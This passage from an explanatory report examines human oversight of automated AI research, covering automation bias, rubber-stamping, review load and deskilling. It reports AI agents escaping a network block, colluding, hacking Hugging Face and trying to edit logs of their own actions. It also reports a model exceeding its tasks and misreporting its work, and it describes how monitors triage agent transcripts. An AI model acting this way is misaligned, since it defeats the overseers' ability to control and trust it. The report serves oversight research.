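A researcher then asked the same model, in an ordinary conversation, to review the experiments and suggest something new. It proposed using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole chatbot, and training only on pairs with a clear difference in quality. The agent had named LoRA as a possible direction early in the automated run but never tried it. The researcher spent about five minutes on guidance.

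Prolific then had 305 people make 1,507 comparisons between answers from the five versions, without knowing which version had written which answer.

| Version of the chatbot | Automatic score | How often people preferred it to the untrained version (95 percent interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's early version | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2–61.0) |
| Agent's final version | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2–60.8) |
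| After the conversation, with fewer added parameters | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6–74.2) |
| After the conversation, with more added parameters | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9–67.9) |

People and the metric disagreed only slightly, although Prolific emphasises the disagreement. The agent's versions scored worse than no training on the metric, while people slightly preferred them, by a margin that chance could explain. The highest-scoring version came second in the overall human ranking, but when people compared the top two directly, they chose it 52.1 percent of the time, which is also consistent with chance.

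The type of question made a clearer difference. Prolific's technical report on the study, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, finds that people preferred the lower-scoring version's answer in 60 percent of comparisons about emotional tone but only 29 percent of those about personal advice.

GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, produced the labels that defined the score. Prolific argues that the metric therefore rewarded long, heavily structured answers, reflecting GPT-4's bias toward them. People's comments only partly support this. Praise for detail was the most common theme, appearing in 181 comments, while 116 praised brevity.

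The human judges were also an imperfect standard. When they compared two explanations of why ice floats, all three chose the one that began with the claim that it floats "because it's made of ice". That was probably the better choice, since the other explanation had molecules reaching the speed of sound, but a company that accepted models on preference alone could still end up with one that gave a wrong explanation.

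The study covers one automated run on one small model, and Prolific, which sells access to human judges, has an interest in finding them useful. The researcher's request was also so general that a program could issue it every ten experiments. Deciding whether agreement with GPT-4 was the right goal would be harder to automate. A loop that accepts by score can't check whether the goal is right, and the choice of goal affects every model it produces.

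Developers can also combine a score with human review. To set a record in Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best language model within tight limits, an entry had to beat a score and satisfy reviewers who could read its code. Reviewers accepted 47 of roughly 2,000 submissions as records, and seven of those came from an agent called Aiden, according to AI Engineer's report of a talk by Aiden's developer.

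### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google has already trained a major commercial model using a change that an AI system found through automatic scoring. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic evaluators run and score each version, and the best ones become the starting point for more proposals. Using Gemini, Google's main family of models, AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, one of the main calculations in training, on Google's chips. Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper reports that the change sped up that calculation by an average of 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

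Much of the human checking took place before the search began. The engineers let AlphaEvolve change how the multiplication was divided but not what it computed, so a bad proposal could slow training but not corrupt it. They scored proposals on half of a set of real cases and tested the result on the other half. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary parts of a circuit in a future chip, and the chip's designers then confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

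This work gave the next Gemini model a faster calculation, with little risk of introducing a new behavior. People couldn't be as confident about a change to training data or to a grader, because such a change is meant to alter what the model learns.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its research infrastructure was compromised in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company held that run back while it did smaller training runs, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

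On August 7, OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. OpenAI found that most of the computing power freed by the restriction moved to other models.

The August rules also made pausing the default when people can't decide, whereas most approval processes let the activity continue. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

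On September 20, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If the alert had the highest priority, people took much longer to stop the run than the August rules allowed. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

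Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on October 1. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a harder route.

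People made real decisions in both pauses, because other options were open to them and a different choice would have changed what the company trained. The quality of their information is harder to assess, because AI agents did much of the testing before the October restart and the public account comes from OpenAI. On October 22, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

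### A shelved release

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

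Mint describes the trade-off in this case as one between a model that keeps going when a task gets hard and one that stays within its permissions. OpenAI had largely made that trade-off in training, when it chose which attempts to reward. By the time it had to decide on release, it could accept the result, reject it or order more training.

A release decision also depends on the quality of the tests behind it. OpenAI supported its release of GPT-6 Astra by citing a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted this in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. The two results don't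 strictly contradict each other, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too confident.

Shelving a release protects customers, but the model can still affect its successors. Staff could still use GPT-6.1 Astra to write code or generate training data, or they could continue training from one of its checkpoints. To keep its flaws out of the next model, the lab would have to decide separately about each of those uses.

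### Safety cases before training

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that a safety case should come before the training of frontier models, the most capable ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If one were required before training, the company would have to meet the burden of proof before it had spent much and before the model had done any work.

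For the long-task run, such a case might include the claims that the agents can't reach the internet, that the grader doesn't reward deleting tests, and that someone will stop the run if monitoring fails. A reviewer could then ask for the evidence behind each claim. Because the model doesn't exist yet, the developers would have to argue from smaller models and earlier checkpoints, but new behaviour can appear in a larger model. They could reduce this problem by requiring fresh evidence at fixed points during the run.

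The safety case would also depend on monitoring, which may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that developers can rely less and less on reading models' chains of thought. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". If that confidence falls as models improve, reviewers should find each safety case harder to accept than the last, and a company that finds them easier to accept would have reason to question its standards.

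### Which lineage decisions most put people in charge

Deciding whether to start or resume a large training run probably gives people the most control for the time it takes. These decisions are rare enough for people to spend days on each one. People can block a run by withholding the chips it needs, and refusing at the start wastes far less than discarding a finished model. OpenAI's August delay also shows that a company can use the wait to collect new evidence.

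The decision to let a model work on its successor is less visible than a public release but should get similar attention. Once the model starts that work, its flaws, which until then mainly affect the model itself, can get into code, data and tests that remain in use after the model is gone. People can grant this access in stages, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and learn from each stage before allowing more.

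Approving a large run means approving every change in it, and no one can examine dozens of changes in one meeting. People therefore also need to decide separately on the graders, feedback and data that shape the model's behaviour, before the run combines them. OpenAI traces GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes at several stages, from the data in its initial training to the grading in reinforcement learning. A mistake at any of those stages could likewise make a model worse, and a later vote on the finished model would not show which stage caused the problem.

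Merging code is the easiest of these decisions to delegate, as long as people first limit what the code can affect, as Google's engineers did. Without such limits, the size of a change is a poor guide to how much attention it needs. A one-line edit to a grader can affect the next model more than a thousand lines that make training faster.

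## Why reviewers approve AI-produced research without checking it

Automation bias, or relying on an automated system instead of checking for oneself, leads people to accept wrong output (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). In the long-task example, the researcher makes an error of commission if an agent wrongly reports that longer tasks caused the gain and she repeats the claim without looking at the runs. She makes an error of omission if she never opens a faulty grader's code because the monitoring software raised no alarm.

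Automation bias is one cause of rubber-stamping, which is approving work regardless of its content. But a reviewer who completely distrusts agents may also rubber-stamp their work if she has 200 changes to clear by the evening. A reviewer with a strong automation bias may still reject work with an obvious fault.

### Experiments with imperfect aids

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flight. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a tracking task while watching gauges for events that needed a response. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid was usually right, and students could catch its mistakes by checking the gauges, which were always accurate.

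When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded about 59 percent of the time. Students without an aid responded to the same events about 97 percent of the time, so the events weren't hard to see. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem, even though professionals have more at stake than students in a simulator. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. A second reviewer may therefore add little if both rely on the same agent.

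### Rare errors

People check less when they rarely find problems. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a 1993 experiment in which participants did two flight tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines. Participants caught about 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and about 82 percent when it varied. People whose only task was to watch the engines didn't have this trouble catching failures, which suggests that the others had shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

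A research reviewer can learn the same habit without being lazy. If 5 percent of an agent's results are flawed, a reviewer who perfectly checks a batch of 20 has a 36 percent chance of finding no flaws. After several flawless batches, skimming the next one will seem reasonable. Passi and Singh similarly argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

Skimming may be the right choice. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss the objection that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who divides her attention sensibly will also miss some failures. To call her complacent, researchers need to know how often she should have looked. In AI research, that depends on how common flaws are and how much harm a missed one does. Reviewers learn from experience how common flaws are, but they may never learn how much harm a flaw did after it reached a successor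 model.

Checking less can also make people worse at it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves operators with less practice and less awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. A researcher who has stopped designing experiments may eventually fail to recognise a bad design.

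Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position rather than report a new experiment, and some of their evidence comes from activities far removed from research, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is under way. That is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

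### Fluent output

Readers often take good writing as a sign of good work. This has some basis with human authors, since a muddled report may come from a muddled analysis, but language models write fluently whether or not the analysis is sound. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In another study they cite, experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

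A result can also look right because it has the form an expert expects. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were deliberately testing Claude Code, Codex and other agents on repeatable pieces of ordinary laboratory work. Although the scientists examined the outputs and logs, they at first believed an agent had succeeded when it had used one fruit fly to represent the group, producing an answer that was, in their words, "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

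The laboratory's lead researcher also described an error that is harder to see. In one task, an agent labels each video frame by whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. It calculates the leg's speed, smooths the noise and applies a cutoff. It then keeps only the frames in which a separate file records the fly as walking, because the labels are meaningless when the fly is grooming or standing still.

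The two files have to line up frame by frame. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two languages without adjusting can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without an error message. The speed curve still rises and falls, and the left and right legs still alternate, so the analysis passes the quick visual check that the lead researcher uses to catch larger mistakes.

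These scientists had an advantage because they had chosen the tasks and knew the correct procedure. Passi and Singh's fieldwork is evidence of how an error can escape notice, but it doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

### More work than people can read

By June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that reviewing this code had become the company's bottleneck.

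A reviewer who has time to check only half of what agents deliver may still approve all of it, and the approval record won't show which half she checked.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of Astra read another copy's output, and that about one generation of models earlier, people were still reading the code.

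Two researchers' posts aren't enough to show what is normal at OpenAI. But Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects, where the code and the discussion of it are public. As the projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower still for code from fleets of automated accounts.

Asking people to approve more actions can make the shortage of attention worse. Many agents ask for permission before certain actions, and users who see one request after another develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if they interrupt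 people less, but research on fatigue supports the same conclusion.

### Rejection takes more effort than approval

A reviewer can usually approve work with one click, but to reject it she has to say what is wrong. That may mean rerunning an analysis, writing an explanation and defending it to a colleague who was counting on the result. If she has only a vague suspicion, approving is easier. OpenAI's August rule for security alarms requires people to justify continuing rather than pausing, but ordinary reviews of code and experiments seldom work that way.

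An agent's explanation can make approval even more likely, because a reviewer who disagrees needs a better reason than the one the agent has given for accepting the result. Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, in which people who see a recommendation before forming their own view become more likely to agree with it.

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that the effect depended on what people were accountable for. Students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A company that holds reviewers accountable for how quickly they finish reviews shouldn't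 expect the same benefit.

### What an approval rate can't reveal

Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 5 percent are flawed. An attentive reviewer catches 60 percent of the flawed results and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. A reviewer with automation bias catches only 20 percent of the flawed results but wrongly rejects 2 percent of the sound ones. In the last column of the table, the AI has improved so that only 1 percent of its results are flawed. An attentive reviewer still catches 60 percent of the flawed results, but she wrongly rejects only 23 sound ones because the work is also clearer.

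| | Attentive reviewer | Biased reviewer | Attentive reviewer with a better AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed results | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Flawed results rejected | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Flawed results approved | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Sound results rejected | 95 | 19 | 23 |
| Total approved | 875 (87.5%) | 971 (97.1%) | 971 (97.1%) |

A company that saw its approval rate rise from 87.5 to 97.1 percent couldn't tell whether its reviewers had become careless or its AI had improved. Twice as many flawed results as before would get through if the reviewers had become careless, but only a fifth as many if the AI had improved.

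The general formula shows why:

approval rate = f × (1 − c) + (1 − f) × (1 − w)

Here f is the share of results that are flawed, c is the share of flawed results the reviewer catches, and w is the share of sound results she rejects. The company observes only one number, which depends on all three of these unknowns.

Under the formula, a better AI alone can't explain an approval rate of 97.1 percent. If the attentive reviewer still rejected 10 percent of sound work, her approval rate couldn't exceed 90 percent, even with a perfect AI. She must therefore have become more willing to accept sound work, but the rate doesn't show whether she has good grounds, such as clearer evidence, or has stopped looking for faults.

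Other simple measures can favour the biased reviewer. She makes 59 mistakes, while the attentive reviewer makes 115. Her rejections are right 34 percent of the time (10 of 29), compared with 24 percent for the attentive reviewer (30 of 125). The attentive reviewer stops 20 more flawed results but wrongly rejects 76 more sound ones. Ignoring the extra time it takes, her care is worthwhile only if approving a flawed result does more than 3.8 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That may not be the case for a small experiment that someone will soon repeat, but it very likely is for a grader that will shape the next model.

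Researchers sometimes infer the quality of work from how often reviewers accept it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that others can review before merging. Bot-written pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed were 21.5 percent less likely to merge at any given time than those without a Copilot review. The paper interprets a lower merge rate as a sign of lower average quality or a poorer fit with the project. That may be correct, but the merge rate would also be lower if people were stricter with bots.

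### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were each opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 percent of new pull requests to AI.

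| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that AI software reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9 to 15 percent. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

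The AI's code may have been good enough to need less human review. The revert figures fit this explanation, and so does what developers did after merging. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were busier in general rather than fixing the AI's mistakes. Reviewers also didn't seem to approve AI-written changes without scrutiny. Compared with similar-sized changes by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

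The other reading is that reviewers approved more without checking. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully, but that alone doesn't easily explain the doubling. A flat revert rate is also weak evidence of quality, because someone has to notice a bad change before reverting it. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

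Reviewers probably did about as much careful work as before and let most of the additional pull requests through without it. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If each reviewer kept writing the same number of commented reviews, the share of pull requests receiving one would fall by about half, which is close to the observed drop from 39 to 21 percent. This explanation is simpler than attributing the drop to good code or growing carelessness.

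It is unclear whether quality suffered. AI reviewers may have caught flaws that people no longer looked for, so the stable revert rate can't be credited entirely to the AI that wrote the code or to the human reviewers. The measures also miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and the AI-written share rose most steeply in the last months of the study, leaving little time for slow problems to appear. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. In AI research, a flat revert rate would be even less reassuring, because a wrong conclusion about an experiment doesn't crash a program and may give nobody a reason to recheck it.

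### Public code projects

Studies of public GitHub projects have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined AI-assisted pull requests. Of those that merged, 79.0 percent had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Pull requests from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers were concentrating on the contributors who knew the code least.

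*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones. Four agents' pull requests received more comments than human ones, but all five agents' merged faster on average. The paper suggests that developers may give Codex, whose pull requests merged fastest, simpler and better-defined tasks, in which case quick approval may be appropriate.

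One of the two studies is about people using AI, and the other is about agents writing pull requests themselves. Reviewers may be more alert when they know an agent wrote the change than when a colleague submits it under her own name. Comment counts are evidence of human attention only if they exclude bots, which wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

### Fifty cases a week

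Because its agents generate so much activity, Anthropic uses software to choose what people see. One of its monitoring systems reads agent transcripts and flags about 100,000 a week. According to Mint, the flagged transcripts go through further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people, or one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags about one or two in every 1,000 transcripts. If that rate is right, the system reads roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one to two million of them.

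Having software pick the 50 most suspicious of 100,000 flagged transcripts each week for people to review avoids some causes of rubber-stamping. Reviewers have time to study each case, and they have good reason to stay alert because the cases were picked as the most suspicious. The greater risk is that serious cases go unseen, because people have only the software's judgment that the other 99,950 transcripts can wait. If one flagged transcript in 1,000 contained something serious, there would be 100 such cases a week, and at least half would never reach a person, even if the software ranked every case perfectly.

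The published figures don't show whether the real number of serious cases is anywhere near that high. They also don't show whether Anthropic escalates 50 because only about 50 deserve human attention or because its staff have time for only about 50. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the transcripts the software set aside.

### Approvals that become training data

Careless approvals can also affect later models if a company treats them as evidence of good work. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve work that is confident and easy to skim, training on those approvals makes the model produce more of it, and the next round of work is even harder to review critically. Bowkis and colleagues had already argued that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss. In the feedback loop, reviewers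 may also miss more errors over time, partly because of how the model has learned to write.

This loop can arise without anyone intending it. In the example of 1,000 results, a company that trained its next model on the biased reviewer's approvals would be training it to treat 40 flawed results as good work. If most of the 40 had passed because they came with a reassuring summary, the model would learn to write reassuring summaries. Mitchell and colleagues offer the loop as a hypothesis and don't demonstrate it in a working system. A company could test it by checking whether its agents' reports become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers spend less time on each one.

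## The argument for keeping human judgment steps

People who want to keep human judgment steps as AI improves give five main reasons:

- A person may catch errors that an AI shares with the AIs reviewing it.
- People who keep making decisions keep the skill to take over.
- People can halt a process that has to wait for them.
- Work that needs many people's cooperation is harder for a few to misuse.
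- Those who answer for the consequences should make the choices.

These are reasons to keep real decisions. An approver who signs everything provides almost none of the benefits.

The first two reasons appear together in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and 20 others. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The paper's authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The paper warns that people who become less involved in AI research "could lose both the opportunities and expertise needed to identify and fix problems".

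If a grader is faulty, losing the opportunity would mean that nobody looks at its code, while losing the expertise would mean that someone looks but doesn't recognise the fault. The paper describes this as a risk but doesn't test it. It also doesn't list decisions that people should keep. Its recommendations are mostly for governments, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

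### Independent checking

If an AI system makes mistakes or has aims that its developers didn't intend, an AI reviewer may share them, because it may be a copy of the same model or a different model that learned from similar data. A human reviewer learned in a different way, so is more likely to make different mistakes.

A human reviewer can be useful even if she is worse than the AI. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 percent of flaws. With two more copies that miss the same flaws, 10 percent still get through. But if a person misses 40 percent of flaws, and her misses are independent of the AI's, only 4 percent get past both.

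The July 2026 incident that METR investigated at OpenAI gives some reason to worry about shared aims. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. The incident shows that copies of an AI may coordinate even when they are meant to work separately, and that a reviewer shouldn't rely on records the agents can edit. It doesn't show that an AI reviewer would cover for another AI, because these agents weren't reviewing each other's research.

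Using a more trustworthy AI as the reviewer only helps if someone can build one. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, points out that automated oversight needs a reliable, aligned overseer, which is one of the things alignment research aims to produce. A company that automates alignment research would therefore be relying on a system it is still trying to develop. Reviewers from several developers might share fewer errors than copies of one model, but models from different developers may still have much in common. When Bisht and colleagues asked ten different models for research ideas, they got only slightly more variety than from one model.

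The main difficulty for this argument is that people can't read most of what agents produce. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each generating 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time researchers could read roughly 100 million words a day, about one ten-thousandth of that. If an AI chooses and summarises what they read, their check is no longer independent of AI.

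People could keep some independence by reading a random sample of the original work. This works well for errors that every copy of a model makes, because they will probably recur. If an error affects 1 in 100 pieces of work, someone who reads 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of coming across it, though they must still recognise it. If it affects 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.3 percent. Human checking is therefore a much better defence against common mistakes than against rare acts of sabotage.

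### Retained skill

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, is the classic source for the argument from skill, and Mitchell and colleagues build on it. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

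Bainbridge describes several ways automation leaves operators less able to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and people can't learn it properly in a classroom because it develops through use and feedback. Finally, an operator who hasn't been controlling the process doesn't know its current state. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

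A researcher who takes over a failed project from agents would face similar problems. She may remember how to design an experiment but not know why the agents abandoned one approach or which earlier results they distrusted. If she has to decide quickly, she can use only what she has time to find out.

The loss of skills may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that early automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. AI companies may be in the same position now, since their senior researchers learned the work before agents could do it. In Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff, some worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. One interviewee also said junior colleagues asked questions less often, which could give those colleagues fewer chances to learn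 judgment from people who have it.

#### Experiments on skill

Experiments have found that people who have had AI help can do worse without it soon afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In one trial, some participants solved fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants who had had access to the AI solved 57 percent of these problems and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

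That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. A second trial instead excluded people based on a test they took before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

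Participants' results seemed to depend on how they used the AI. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the people themselves, although the groups had scored similarly at the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

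A trial by Shen and Tamkin is closer to AI research because it involved programming. According to Anthropic's description, one group completed coding tasks with an AI assistant that could supply the correct code, another worked without it, and both then took a quiz without AI. In *Brainrot*'s (2026) summary of the results for 52 participants, those with AI weren't significantly faster, and they were weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, especially if they had used the AI passively. Debugging is one of the skills people need to catch errors in AI-written code.

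These experiments are mostly about learning. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can replace practice and make people less willing to persist, but it probably doesn't destroy their existing ability to do fractions. The evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes mainly from medicine.

#### The colonoscopy dispute

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, experienced doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced such software and in 22.4 percent afterward. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the drop as an early signal that needs further testing, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

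*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the criticisms. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Other measures that should have fallen if the doctors had lost skill, such as the number of adenomas found per procedure, didn't fall significantly.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect directly in a trial that ran from 2021 to 2025. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

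| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors did significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This is good evidence against a large, rapid loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, partly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The AI also made no clear difference to the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

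Together, the studies support a modest version of the argument. People who let AI give them answers tend to learn less, while the evidence that experts lose established skills is weak and contested. None of the studies tested research judgment, which may fade more slowly than the ability to spot polyps or be harder to recover.

#### Practice without authority

Even if skill fades, a company might preserve it without leaving any real decisions to people. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and researchers could practise on old experiments whose correct interpretation is now known. Bainbridge herself suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical.

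She also pointed out that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody knows about. Practising on old experiments would teach researchers to recognise leaked test data, but might not prepare them for a new way in which agents mislead themselves. It also wouldn't show them what current agents are doing. The argument from skill therefore supports leaving some real decisions to people, but probably only a sample. It also implies that the automated systems that fail least often may need the most spending on human training.

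### The ability to stop

If a process can't continue until a person acts, she can stop it by doing nothing, whereas stopping a process that continues by default requires someone to notice a problem, decide that it is serious and intervene in time. Requiring a human decision therefore creates a chance to stop the process even when the person deciding hasn't found the problem herself. For example, a reviewer who usually skims might withhold approval of a training run because a colleague in another team warned her that morning.

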